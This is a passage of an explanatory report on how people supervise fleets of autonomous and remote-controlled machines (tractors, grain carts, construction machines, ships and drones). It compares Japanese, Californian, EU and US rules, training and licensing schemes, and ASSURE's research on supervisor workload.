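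Few figures show how much attention these fleets need. Sabanto's *Step 5* reports that the company seeded 872 acres in 113.5 operating hours, or 7.7 acres an hour. It mentions pauses but doesn't say how many there were or how long they lasted. The rate measures the tractor's pace, and it could be the same whether a supervisor dealt with one pause a day or twenty.

AGDAILY reports that Carbon Robotics lists frequent stoppages and complex supervision among the barriers to driverless tractors. The company was selling a rival system, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that a tractor rarely needs human attention. Washington State University's *Optimizing Autonomous Sprayers for Washington Orchards* describes a tested sprayer and suggests that one operator could oversee several such machines, though this is not a measured ratio.

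John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that hours without an injury are only a start in showing that a machine is safe. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, he asks for records of what each machine encountered, how its safety functions performed, and the conditions during close calls. A thousand hours without an incident in an empty field are little evidence that a machine is safe in a field beside a footpath. To assess supervision, the records would also need to include the time from each alert to a response and from the response to a restart. The manufacturers' software probably logs much of this already.

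### Harvesters and grain carts

In most of these fleets, the machines work in parallel. World Agri-Tech's *I wanted to disrupt the industry* explains that several Sabanto tractors can run separate missions within one job. If one stops, the others can usually carry on with their own parts of the field.

A combine harvester and its grain cart depend on each other much more closely. The cart has to arrive before the combine's tank is full. If the combine unloads while moving, the cart also has to match its speed and stay under the spout. PTx, a farm technology company, first launched its OutRun retrofit kit for driverless grain carts, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Ties between Canadian startup, Nebraska U lead to new tech facility*.

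If the combine fills its tank every 12 minutes and the cart needs 9 minutes to collect a load, empty it and return, the cart has 3 minutes to spare. If the cart then stops at an obstacle and help takes 10 minutes, the combine stands idle for 7 minutes. A tillage tractor that stopped for the same reason would delay only its own work.

Where the combine still has a driver, the driver is well placed to notice a late cart, because it will soon hold up their own work. But they are busy steering the combine, so they would have to stop harvesting to take control of the cart. A remote operator could do this while the driver keeps harvesting, provided the two can talk to each other and the field has a signal.

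## Rules for people who supervise unmanned machines on sites and farms

Most safety rules for heavy machinery assume that somebody is sitting in the cab. An expert panel at Japan's labour ministry has been working out what rules should apply to unmanned machines, and it proposes limits on what one supervisor may do at once. California has mostly kept its old rule that a tractor working near people needs an operator at the controls.

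Japan has licences and skills courses for people who drive heavy machines, but its safety law has no precautions or skill requirements written for remote or autonomous operation. According to a transport ministry briefing, the government's deregulation advisers had heard that contractors were hesitant to adopt such operation because they could not tell what would satisfy the law. The advisers also wanted local labour inspectors to refer such questions to headquarters, so that offices would not each invent their own rules.

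The panel met eight times from November 2025 and published its interim report on 29 June 2026. It heard from organisations that deal with construction machines, cranes, port equipment, factory vehicles, and farm and forestry machines. Its conclusions are not yet binding. Working groups will propose measures for each type of machine, and the ministry may then change the law or issue guidelines.

### Japan's four cases

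The labour ministry's panel starts by distinguishing four cases, based on whether people and machines share the space and who controls the machine in normal operation. Areas where people and machines mix need the strictest precautions, and the ministry's summary of the panel's report gives examples of these.

| | Autonomous operation | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines mix | The machine detects people and other machines all around it and stops by itself. Supervisors and nearby workers can also stop it. | The driver judges the danger and can talk to workers nearby. The machine stops if the link fails or lags badly. |
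| Access-controlled zone | The same kinds of precaution, relaxed as far as the zone keeps people out | The same kinds of precaution, relaxed as far as the zone keeps people out |

The precautions a site needs can change within a day. If a contractor opens the zone to surveyors every morning, the precautions for mixed areas apply until the zone closes again.

The panel makes manufacturers mainly responsible for the safety of what the machine does by itself, and contractors for the zone, the staffing and the training. Both are responsible for the system around the machine, including the radio link, the sensors on the site and the people who watch. A machine that detects people very reliably can therefore make up for a weaker system around it, while one that detects them poorly needs more help from the supervisor. This is a sensible way to think about fleet size, because one person may safely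 watch more machines if they detect people more reliably.

The panel's scheme lists driving skill only for remote operation. Supervisors of autonomous machines need training in what the machines can do and how to respond when something goes wrong. But the panel also wants the law to depend on the mode a machine is in, and a takeover switches it from autonomous to remote. So a supervisor who may have to take over would presumably also need a driver's qualification, even if they take over only once a month.

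To keep the two modes separate, the panel wants any switch between them to be deliberate and made only when it is safe. It also wants a visible sign on the machine showing which mode it is in, so that a mechanic nearby can tell whether a person or a computer will make the next movement.

### One machine to drive, several to watch

According to the panel, a remote driver should drive only one machine at a time, because remote driving takes the same continuous attention as driving from the cab. A supervisor of autonomous machines may watch several. The panel says the number should depend on the type of machine and the risk, but does not suggest a figure. To take over one machine, the supervisor must hand over the others or stop them safely.

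The transport ministry's *自動施工の取組について* (2026) describes a beach-nourishment job in Komatsu where the same person drove the excavator remotely and dispatched the automated carrier. The operator worked in a heated room instead of on a winter beach where waves could break over the machines.

With a single carrier, the panel's rule would have almost no drawback. If loading takes 5 minutes and the carrier's trip takes 8, the excavator has nothing to fill during those 8 minutes, so the operator can let go of the controls and watch. The machines move 4.6 loads an hour with or without the rule, although under it the operator can't heap up material for the next load while the carrier is away.

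A second carrier would change this. Without the rule, one carrier travels while the operator fills the other, and the pair deliver two loads every 13 minutes, or 9.2 an hour. With the rule and no colleague to watch, both carriers have to stand still during loading, so two loads take 18 minutes and output falls to 6.7 an hour. The contractor would have to decide whether the 2.5 loads lost each hour are worth another person's wage.

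The ministry also reports that the work in Komatsu took about one and a half times as long as usual. If it would normally have needed two drivers, one person did in 1.5 days what two would have done in one, which saved a quarter of the labour instead of half. The remote and automated machines handled only about a tenth of the 15,800 cubic metres, so the operators had little time to get faster.

The three trucks in Florida fit the panel's categories less neatly, because their operator drives each one for part of every trip. Remote operation requires an operator who can step in at once. An operator who is backing one truck up to an excavator can't do that for the other two, so those must count as autonomous, and somebody has to be watching them.

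Kajima engineers Izushi and Hamamoto write that one remote operator can run several machines from the central control room. This fits the panel's rule if the operator drives them in turn, for example trimming a slope at one dam in the morning and at another in the afternoon. Each excavator stands idle while the operator drives the other. At Naruse, a colleague in the same room could also watch the autonomous fleet.

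Some contractors are much more cautious than the panel. The transport ministry's *遠隔施工の取組について* (2026) includes a job on a small erosion-control dam, where the contractor Himeno-gumi drove an excavator and a carrier remotely. It posted one person at each machine to watch it at all times in case of a malfunction, so a count of remote drivers alone would have missed at least two people. The company wanted to practise for recovery work after a major earthquake, not to save labour.

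The main weakness of the panel's rule is that it applies only when the supervisor starts to drive. A supervisor who spends ten minutes reading error messages or replanning a route isn't watching the other machines either, but doesn't have to hand them over. A contractor could fix this by applying the same condition to any task that keeps the supervisor from watching the fleet for more than about a minute.

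### The site rules already in use

The transport ministry's safety rules of March 2024 leave the number of machines per person to the contractor. The ministry recommends but does not require that somebody watch the unmanned area. A contractor that has the area watched must name a person responsible for watching it. The ministry adds that using several methods of watching at once is safer.

The contractor must also decide in advance who inspects the machines, who manages the software and what each person does when a machine fails. Everyone involved needs a radio or an equally immediate way to communicate. New workers learn which areas they may not enter, and those who work with the machines learn the rules for entering the area in an emergency. The contractor's plan must describe this training and how it will be recorded, but the ministry sets no syllabus, test or minimum number of hours.

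These are standard precautions, and a contractor may replace any of them with another measure that reduces the risk as much. This flexibility helps on unusual ground but makes the rules hard to enforce. The ministry has found no serious accidents on the trial jobs that used the precautions in fiscal 2024 and 2025. However, there were only 13 such jobs, and some of those counted in the second year had not finished, so we can't infer much about how well the machines were supervised.

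Manufacturers, who deal with both ministries, asked the labour ministry's panel to keep the two sets of rules consistent. If the rules differ, a contractor might satisfy the client's ministry and still fail a labour inspection.

### Does a supervisor need to be a driver?

The most open dispute in the hearings was about operators' skills. The Japan Federation of Construction Contractors wants operators to hold the licence for the ordinary, manned machine and either understand the whole system or work with an engineer who does. The federation thinks unmanned operation feels so different from sitting in the cab that companies should appoint dedicated staff for it.

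Japan's construction machinery association, JCMA, wants easier requirements for remote drivers than for people in the cab. It told the panel that contractors now use licence holders for both jobs, and that relaxing this would open remote driving to disabled people, among others.

As a compromise, the equipment manufacturers suggested that people who have completed an existing skills course take an additional one on unmanned machines. If the government creates a new licence instead, they want it to be open to a wide range of people. They also asked which country's law applies when someone in Japan remotely drives a machine in another country.

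None of the three gave the panel evidence of how well licensed and unlicensed people drive remotely. The ministry's summary of the hearing leans towards the view of the federation and the manufacturers that remote operators should have the knowledge and skill of a manned operator, plus an understanding of the system. JCMA still has a point, because some of what a licence tests doesn't matter for remote work. Remote operators need to know how steep a slope a loaded truck can take just as much as manned operators do, but they don't need to know how to climb safely in and out of the cab. A remote licence could keep the first kind of requirement and drop the second.

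The Japan Crane Association would require a crane licence and a safety course for a crane's remote driver, the operations manager and anyone who would climb up and drive the crane in an emergency. People who only monitor the crane would need just the safety course, and they could press the stop button but not move the load.

According to the contractors' federation, a remote crane driver must not only hold the licence but also be able to judge distance from a flat screen, allow for the delay between moving a lever and seeing the result, and recognise when the network is failing. The federation recommends practice with simulated emergencies as well as training on the real crane.

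In farming and forestry, training for unmanned machines already builds on ordinary driving skills. An industry guideline for robot farm machines is written for users who can drive the ordinary version. Under the guideline, the manufacturer teaches them the rest through classroom and practical training. Forestry operators take the legally required training for manned tree harvesters and log carriers, then a separate course on automatic driving. The makers of driverless factory vehicles, by contrast, told the panel that their vehicles have no operator whose skills could be tested.

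The crane association's division of duties would probably suit earthmoving too. In the laboratory where two people supervised 12 robot arms, one person also watched while the other drove, and Sabanto's first remote tractor operator had worked in benefits administration. Neither case measured safety, but both suggest that watching a fleet does not require years of driving experience. However, a licensed driver has to be available whenever a machine needs one.

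### Courses for controllers and coordinators

Kajima has written a training course on its automated fleet for contractors' staff. The person who controlled six machines near Sendai took it, but Izushi and Hamamoto do not give its length, its contents or any standard that trainees had to reach. One employee's success is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often the course would fail to prepare someone.

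Kajima's software copies the way skilled operators work and can run on any number of machines, so Izushi and Hamamoto expect that companies will not have to train many skilled drivers and will train controllers instead. This is hard to reconcile with the federation's demand for licensed drivers, at least in the long run, because if few people learn to drive bulldozers, there will be few licence holders to deal with trouble.

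The transport ministry's plans focus instead on "coordinators" who can help regional builders introduce automated machines. The ministry has interviewed contractors and developers about the skills this takes. Its textbook outline covers machine control, radio links, the law, data security, work plans and examples from real sites. It aims to prepare the training in fiscal 2025 and 2026 and to have coordinators in place after that.

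A coordinator would choose the machines, assess the risks, lay out the zones and arrange the communications. Watching from the control room is only one of the tasks the ministry lists, alongside checking the quantity and quality of the finished work. Someone could learn the whole textbook and still not know what to do when three trucks stop at once. The ministry's roadmap also includes training for remote operators, but the ministry has not outlined a course for them in the same detail.

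Japan's Public Works Research Institute has a three-day course that prepares engineers who already program robots to write software for construction machines, rather than to operate them. The engineers spend one day learning how the machines work and two days making simulated ones drive and dig. The institute planned to try the course at several universities and companies in fiscal 2026.

Few sources report how long operators actually take to learn. The operators in Komatsu got used to their two machines in about a week, according to the ministry. By then they were comfortable with routine loading, but they may have seen few faults.

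### What sixteen mariners thought a remote operator needs

Researchers in shipping have studied the skills of remote operators more closely. In *遠隔操船者の能力要件（1隻監視）* (加藤, 2026), Yuki Kato of Japan's Marine Technical College reports on simulator experiments in which a container ship sails itself along the coast while two operators on land watch it. The junior operator keeps a lookout, reports anything unusual and steers on instruction. The senior operator decides when to take over and how to avoid another ship.

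The 16 participants, including nine captains and a harbour pilot, worked in pairs. Each held at least a third-grade navigation licence and had spent at least a year at sea since getting it. When another ship came too close, the automatic system raised an alert, and the senior member of the pair moved from the monitoring desk to a simulated bridge and changed course. A second experiment added a communication delay.

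The warning time may be the most useful number for other industries. The system alerts the operators when a ship is within 12 minutes of passing too close. Kato shows that the researchers arrived at this figure by allowing 195 seconds based on earlier experiments, 316 seconds for the ship to turn, 104 for the two ships to pass and 60 for moving between workstations. These add up to 675 seconds, or a little over 11 minutes.

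A contractor could do the same calculation for a takeover on a haul road. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice an alert, 30 to understand it and 10 to connect to the truck, the truck has to be able to wait safely for at least a minute. If it kept moving at 20 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 330 metres in that time. Earthmoving machines therefore need to stop before they alert the supervisor, whereas a ship can keep sailing while people decide what to do. The transport ministry's site rules contain no such time budget.

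After the experiments, the participants rated how necessary each skill on a list was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of the skills came from the international standards for ships' officers, such as reading radar, understanding how the ship handles and checking who has control of the rudder. On average, the participants rated every skill as necessary for both jobs, so the survey could not identify any that a remote operator could do without. This is unsurprising, since people who have spent years earning a qualification are likely to think it matters.

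In their written comments, they stressed specific tasks for the junior job, such as picking out dangerous ships and using instruments to make up for not feeling the wind and waves. They stressed sea experience, knowledge of the law and a sense of responsibility for the senior job. People with at least five years at sea linked the decision to take over to the ship's handling and the whole voyage plan, while those with less linked it mainly to system alerts.

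Kato concludes that people can learn the junior job through step-by-step skills training, but that the senior job requires roughly five years at sea and discussion of difficult decisions. These conclusions are based on opinions, and only five participants had less than five years of experience. Kato does not report whether the experienced participants avoided the other ship any better. Kato's five-year estimate also assumes that both operators are on land. If an officer on board could make the decisions, the people on land might need less experience.

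The experiments covered one ship at a time. Kato notes that with several ships, another person would have to watch the rest while the senior operator steers one. The labour ministry's panel reached the same conclusion for bulldozers, though it would also let the supervisor stop the other bulldozers, which is harder to do with ships at sea.

### California's operator at the controls

California requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment, which in effect limits each person to one machine. The rule dates from 1977, according to Hampton. Agri-Pulse traces it to driverless tomato harvesters, which steered themselves along the furrows and put workers at risk.

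In 2019, equipment makers asked California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to change the rule. Board staff thought it worth discussing how to protect people who work with or near such machines, and how to keep others out of their path. But Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the rule, found too little research on the machines' safety, and the board refused the request.

The tractor maker Monarch tried again in December 2021 with a detailed proposal, which is described in the board's decision on the petition. A new tractor would first run for up to 500 hours or one year with an operator on board. It would then run for another 500 hours across all four seasons with nobody on board, while a remote operator on the farm received an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. It could advance only if there had been no accidents, injuries or close calls. The tractor would also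 have to stop before anyone came within seven feet of it, whatever implement it was pulling.

A thousand hours without an injury would prove very little about a tractor's safety, because one that injured somebody once every 20,000 hours on average would still have a 95 per cent chance of passing. Close calls are more common and so more informative, but a company that had to restart the count after each one would have a strong reason not to record them. The seven-foot limit is also flawed, because a 20-foot cultivator behind a five-foot-wide tractor sticks out seven and a half feet on each side and could hit someone standing outside the limit.

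Cal/OSHA objected mainly to the lack of data. Monarch had just received a temporary exemption to test its tractors, and the agency wanted to see the results before changing the rule. Board staff suggested that a committee meet in the meantime to discuss supervision of the machines, among other topics. *FWEDA* (2022), a notice from a group of equipment dealers, records that the board rejected the petition in June 2022 by four votes to three. The board did not take up the staff's suggestion either.

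Monarch's trial produced no data on how safe the tractors were around workers, because no workers were in the fields. The state was waiting for this evidence, but its own rule made it almost impossible to collect. Agri-Pulse reported that several board members also criticised the trial for leaving out farmworkers' unions.

At a later hearing, some of the objections from labour groups concerned supervision. According to Agri-Pulse, they asked what would happen if a tractor lost its connection, if eight tractors stopped at once, or if the operator needed a bathroom break. The last question matters because a farm with a single supervisor has nobody to take over during breaks, so it must either stop the fleet each time or leave it unwatched.

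Cal/OSHA softened its position in August 2024 and now allows driverless tractors where no workers are in the danger zone. In November the board set up a committee, which according to Agri-Pulse had 26 members from farming, manufacturing, labour, universities and state agencies. The committee met three times in 2025, once for a demonstration in a field.

The committee found almost no injury data from anywhere, because accident reports do not separate driverless tractors from ordinary ones. Agri-Pulse describes the four options that the staff then offered the board:

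- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- approve each type of machine before sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule and keep granting exemptions case by case

Growers and manufacturers disliked the first three. The California Farm Bureau's Bryan Little called the existing ban absurd because it covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already run. He doubted that an agency with a long backlog could approve each new machine without serious delays. A winegrowers' representative feared hundreds of applications, and an investor warned that start-ups would run out of money while they waited. Employers also objected to Cal/OSHA's proposed limits on speed and power. Commercial machines run at 8 to 12 miles an hour and exceed those limits, according to Cal-OSHA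 Reporter's *Flash Report*.

Their safety argument is stronger than their cost argument. Driverless sprayers keep people away from chemicals, and driverless tractors remove the risk of a driver falling off. The rule may therefore protect field workers but put drivers at greater risk. The state does not have the accident figures needed to measure either effect.

Rob Carrion, who represents the operating engineers' union on the committee, wants more information on accidents and near misses before the state decides. Growers also want data, and the winegrowers proposed letting the machines run for an interim period while California gathers it. The two sides disagree about whether workers should be in the field during that period. A trial with a few consenting crews, observers and mandatory reporting of near misses might satisfy some people on both sides, though it would need more machines and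 many more hours than Monarch's trial.

The old rule was still in force in August 2026, when Coryell (2026) reported in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards* that it hindered the use of autonomous machines that fight vine disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of sprays. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board called a stakeholder meeting on the subject for 1 December. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* still lists the sections of the code that might change as "TBD", so a new rule is probably some way off.

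### European law and international standards

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies in full from January 2027. Japan's equipment manufacturers told the labour ministry's panel that the regulation will tighten the certification of high-risk machines and require remote monitoring of autonomous machines and protection against cyberattacks on them.

The regulation requires manufacturers to build a supervision function into autonomous mobile machines where relevant. The function must send the supervisor accurate information about what the machine is doing and where, and warn of any danger that needs a person to step in. The supervisor may use it only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the working area directly or through cameras. The machine must not run unless the function is active.

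This would rule out a common failure, in which a machine keeps operating after the supervisor's screen has failed. It does less to help when the screen works but nobody is looking at it. The regulation also does not specify how many machines one person may supervise. A supervisor can easily keep an accurate picture of one roller in mind, but with 14 machines could miss the information that mattered even if every machine supplied everything required.

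Farm machines have their own international standard, ISO 18497. A Californian board's decision records that its staff described the 2018 edition as a set of definitions and general principles without specific benchmarks. The 2024 edition has four parts, which cover design, protection from obstacles, operating zones and test methods. Japan's agricultural research organisation uses the test methods to check whether robot tractors, rice transplanters and combines can detect people. It also checks that each machine shows its supervisor whether it is running automatically, ready to do so or unable to.

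Little wants California to allow machines that meet international standards. This would give growers a clear test and spare the state from approving each model, but ISO 18497 mainly covers the machine. A tractor can meet it even if its supervisor is watching 11 others or has had no training, so California would still need a rule for the supervisor.

ISO 17757 sets safety criteria for autonomous earthmoving and mining machines and the systems around them, and gives guidance on using them safely. The contractors' federation named only one international standard for unmanned construction machines to the panel, ISO 23725. Both standards can help a contractor choose and set up a fleet, but neither certifies that a particular person is fit to supervise it.

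## How drone pilots are trained and licensed

Aviation authorities have long decided who may fly drones, so their schemes are an obvious model for qualifying people who supervise bulldozers or tractors. Most test whether one person can fly one aircraft, which suits drones less well now that they increasingly fly themselves and one person can watch several. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes to stop certifying individuals and make companies responsible for their staff's competence.

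### A written test in the United States

Anyone in the United States who flies a drone under 55 pounds for work normally needs a remote pilot certificate under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules. Applicants must score at least 70 per cent on a 60-question multiple-choice test covering subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures, but they don't have to take a flight test. The certificate doesn't expire, but holders must complete free online training every two years to keep using it. The FAA has registered more than 480,000 of these pilots, according to Flying's *FAA Seeks More Feedback on Consequential Drone Rule* (2026).

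The FAA explains the lack of a flight test in the preamble to its new proposal (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). It regards most people who fly under Part 107 as hobbyists and others who may not know the rules, so it tests their knowledge. But it also acknowledges that these drones rely heavily on hand flying, which a written test can't measure. Cost is probably a better explanation, since flight tests for nearly half a million people would be expensive and a small drone can do only limited damage. That reasoning would not apply to a 55-tonne dump truck, which could do far more damage.

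### Practical tests for riskier flights

European Union rules sort drone flights by risk. Most flights in the lowest-risk "open" category require the pilot to pass an online theory test. Flying a somewhat heavier drone near people requires a second theory exam and some practical training, but pilots can train alone and declare that they have done it.

Independent checks of flying skill begin at the next level, the "specific" category. It includes two standard scenarios, one for flights within the pilot's sight in populated areas and one for flights beyond the pilot's sight in sparsely populated areas. Both take place over ground that the operator controls, much like the closed zone on a dam site. For these scenarios, pilots must pass a theory exam and a practical assessment. For other flights in this category, the operator submits a risk assessment, and the authority approves the whole operation,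 including the crew's training. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, fall into a "certified" category, which requires licensed pilots.

The United Kingdom kept this structure after leaving the EU. Its General Visual Line of Sight Certificate, which many commercial pilots hold, requires a theory exam and a flight test.

Japan introduced two classes of drone licence in December 2022. Both require a written test, a practical test and a physical check, although graduates of a registered school can skip the official practical test. The second-class licence is meant for flights where the operator keeps the area under the drone clear of other people. Flying without keeping that area clear requires a first-class licence, a certified aircraft and the transport ministry's permission. Pilots can make many lower-risk flights without either licence.

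| Qualification | Theory test | Practical test | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | Yes | No | No expiry, online training every 2 years |
| EU open category, basic | Yes, online | No | 5 years |
| EU open category, near people | Yes | No, pilots declare their own practice | 5 years |
| EU standard scenarios | Yes | Yes | 5 years |
| UK General Visual Line of Sight Certificate | Yes | Yes | 5 years |
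| Japan, first and second class | Yes | Yes, by examination or at a registered school | 3 years |

Japan's distinction would suit construction well. A contractor could require less of someone supervising rollers behind a strong barrier than of someone whose machines share the ground with surveyors.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for civil aviation, sets standards for licensing remote pilots of large drones that fly internationally on instruments, in the same system as airliners. These standards took effect in November 2022. Applicants have to demonstrate knowledge and skill and pass a medical assessment, so the licence is much closer to an airline pilot's than to a Part 107 certificate.

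### The proposed US rules for flight beyond sight

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes new rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The rules were still under White House review in early December 2026, so the requirements could change. Ryan reports that the FAA had already published the proposal 11 months late.

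Under the proposal, an operating company would have an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, none of whom would need a pilot's certificate. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the operations supervisor, in practice a manager, would be responsible for overall safety and for ensuring that staff are properly trained. The flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene if necessary, as the supervisor of a construction fleet does.

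Operators would need either a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for larger or riskier operations. The agricultural pilots' association, NAAA, reads the proposal as requiring both roles in either case. But DroneXL notes that a flight coordinator would be needed only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. Some drones could therefore fly with nobody watching them, if the FAA approved.

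Companies would train their own coordinators in subjects that largely overlap with the Part 107 test. According to DroneXL, each coordinator would also need at least five hours' experience in the past 12 months with the particular make and model of drone, supervised by a qualified person. Staff would not need a medical certificate but would undergo security checks. They could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest before each shift and one day off a week.

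The coordinator's controls would be deliberately simple, with buttons or a touchscreen to change the drone's speed, height or heading, but no joystick to fly it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that operators objected to this in their comments on the proposal.

Barring coordinators from flying by hand makes some sense for drones. The company doesn't have to keep their hand-flying skills fresh, and a drone in trouble can often hover, return or land by itself. But a truck stuck in a rut needs someone to work it free, so a construction company would still need people with driving skill even if it removed the manual controls.

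### License the pilot or approve the company

The FAA wants to abandon individual certificates mainly because software would do most of what pilots now do. It wants to make the company responsible instead, since the company chooses the aircraft and employs the staff. In an earlier account of the proposal, DLA Piper (2025) says that each company would have to design suitable training, keep records, and ensure that its people are qualified and fit for duty. Companies that need an operating certificate would also have to set up a formal training programme and a system for managing safety risks.

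A strong argument for this approach is that supervisors can fail for many reasons outside their control. A licensed pilot cannot add a colleague to an understaffed control room or correct a faulty software update, but the company can. Company training can also cover the exact aircraft and alarms a coordinator will work with, whereas a national exam has to be general.

Drone companies also want a system that lets them expand. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the trade association AUVSI, argues that the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions has made expansion difficult. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that experts see economic benefits in missions with little or no supervision, such as infrastructure inspection, but that some of them found the FAA proposal's distinctions about oversight inconsistent.

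Pilots' groups including AOPA, which represents private pilots, and the airline pilots' union ALPA oppose the proposal, according to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*. They object to its lighter training requirements, fearing that companies left to set their own standards will set low ones. They also object to giving drones right of way over some crewed aircraft, a dispute that would remain even if every coordinator had a licence.

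Pilot Institute, which sells pilot training, compares flight coordinators with the dispatchers who help plan and monitor airline flights. Dispatchers need an FAA certificate and 200 hours of approved training, according to DroneXL (2025), while coordinators would have no comparable test. The 200 hours are a complete course, so they are not directly comparable with the coordinator's five hours of recent experience on one drone model. A company could add weeks of classes to the five hours, but the requirement is weak because some companies might not.

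Pilot Institute, a training company that would gain customers from the change, wants coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an additional rating for autonomous flight beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA's advisory committee had already recommended in 2022 that the agency update the knowledge and testing requirements for pilots seeking such a rating, according to Drone Pilot Ground School (2026), another training company.

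AOPA (2025) proposes that the FAA either license these staff or set a training standard that every operator must meet. A common standard seems the better option because companies could still teach their own systems, and the FAA could inspect the training before an accident occurs. A test at the end would also help workers change employers, because a new company would know at least what they had learned.

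In the EU, pilots flying in the standard scenarios need individual certificates, and an organisation with a proven safety system can apply for a certificate that lets it authorise some of its own flights. Japan's construction industry will probably also need to combine individual licensing with company responsibility, because the labour ministry's panel makes contractors responsible for training while the contractors' federation wants licensed operators.

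### One person with several drones

Under Part 107, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. Waiver holders have passed the same written test as everyone else, and the certificate doesn't show whether they can divide their attention between aircraft. The European certificates and Japanese licences don't certify a pilot for a particular number of drones either. Authorities consider the number when they approve the operation.

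Under the proposed Part 108, a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person could safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). The rule would not set one maximum number of drones for everyone. According to DroneXL, the manufacturer would have to allow flights with several drones, and the FAA would judge each proposal.

This test is much stricter than one based on average workload because it includes emergencies. Suppose a coordinator can watch 20 drones on an ordinary day, but a storm forces all of them to land and each landing needs a minute of the coordinator's attention. The last drone waits 19 minutes. If the drones can safely wait for only five minutes, the coordinator can supervise at most six, unless the drones can select their own landing sites or a colleague can help.

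Package delivery companies now work under waivers, exemptions and individual approvals. The approved number of drones per pilot depends on the aircraft, the software and the area, so another company cannot simply adopt it. For the same reason, the limit of three drones per pilot for Hylio's night spraying isn't a useful guide to delivery.

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), the final report of project A26 for the FAA, models a larger ratio, with one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones. The scenario is based on public information and interviews with industry experts, and the number is an assumption, not an approved limit.

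Those experts expected each drone to have an unexpected event about once a week and to handle most of them by itself. If 100 drones each fly 40 hours a week, the fleet would have an event every 24 minutes on average. ASSURE suggests sending events that need a person to a separate specialist, so the supervisor can keep watching the rest of the fleet. It also calls for someone to check that supervisors are paying attention, but a ratio of 100 drones to one supervisor counts neither this person nor the specialist.

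The same estimate shows how little the proposed five hours of experience might teach. Someone who watched a single drone for five hours would have only a 12 per cent chance of seeing an unexpected event:

1 − e^(−5/40) = 0.12

With ten drones, the chance would rise to 71 per cent, though the drones might resolve the event without the trainee's help. Hours of experience are therefore a poor measure of readiness for emergencies. A company could make better use of the five hours by adding simulated failures.

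### What ASSURE's A26 project did

ASSURE is a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. In its A26 project, researchers at Oregon State, Drexel and Kansas State studied what skills a person needs to supervise several drones safely. One of them, Julie Adams, also reported on the exercises with a swarm of 100 robots.

They first reviewed about 100 papers. Next, they broke two imagined jobs into tasks, listed how each could go wrong, and looked at how researchers measure the abilities involved. Finally, they built computer models of the supervisor's workload. They had also planned to test people in simulators, but dropped this in September 2021 to expand the modelling, partly because no suitable systems were available.

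The two jobs were package delivery, in which drones fly independently, and lighting controlled fires along a ridge with up to 11 drones of different kinds. In the fire job, some drones drop burning spheres while others watch the fire, and they have to coordinate. ASSURE calls the delivery drones "loosely coupled" and the fire drones "tightly coupled". Tractors in separate fields differ from trucks that feed a bulldozer in much the same way.

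The fire supervisor has nearly twice as many distinct tasks as the delivery supervisor, including talking to people on the ground and giving orders to two kinds of drones at once. In both jobs, the researchers found more ways to decide or act badly than to misperceive something or lack knowledge. They concluded that once supervisors have the knowledge the job requires, learning to recognise and judge critical situations may matter more than learning further facts.

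This is a good argument against relying on a written test like Part 107's. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers counted the kinds of errors that could occur, not how often they do. A rare gap in knowledge could still cause more accidents than many kinds of small slips.

The analysis also shows that training cannot fix everything. The team identified 78 possible causes of bad decisions, of which 18 involved automation. Four of these were hardware or software failures, which need repairs. The other 14 came from people misunderstanding the automation or trusting it too much or too little, which better training or a clearer display might correct.

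### The abilities a supervisor needs

ASSURE's review of measurements highlighted workload, situation awareness and attention. Workload is hard to treat as an aptitude because it depends on the job as well as the person. An employer could test whether someone keeps performing well as workload rises, but the score would depend on the system used in the test.

The researchers could not say which abilities matter most or how they combine. They found no validated measure of multitasking for people supervising several drones and warned that scores from laboratory tasks might not predict performance in the field. Teamwork may matter too, but they found little research on which coordination skills a supervisor needs.

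There is little basis yet for an aptitude test to identify good fleet supervisors. An employer could give applicants a trial on its own simulator, which would at least resemble the job. It should then check whether high scorers miss fewer problems at work, and change the trial if they don't.

How much training operators need is just as uncertain. ASSURE expects automation to reduce the need for courses lasting weeks or months, and the industry experts thought that delivery supervisors might need only a high school education and some training. But the researchers also found that nobody knew how much training or expertise operators need to handle unexpected events. A short course may be enough for normal operations but leave operators unprepared when several drones lose contact.

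### What the workload models can show

The A26 team used IMPRINT, a US Army program that simulates a worker's tasks and adds up the demands of those tasks. By default, each additional drone increased the workload by the same amount. The researchers thought this was unrealistic but found no suitable model based on real fleets, so they used a logarithmic curve based on studies of how people search a screen instead.

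With a purely logarithmic curve, going from 50 drones to 100 adds the same work as going from five to ten, so large fleets look much more manageable than they would if each drone added an equal amount. The curve may describe scanning a screen quite well, but not managing 50 drones that each need a separate decision.

The team ran 8,875 simulated trials of normal delivery work and 11,700 with unexpected events. Workload rose with the number of drones and with how many took off at once, although many effects were small. During unexpected events, workload depended most on the procedure. Handing the affected drone to a specialist added less work than personally handling a lost link or a collision. An airspace emergency could reduce the supervisor's workload, because grounded drones no longer needed watching.

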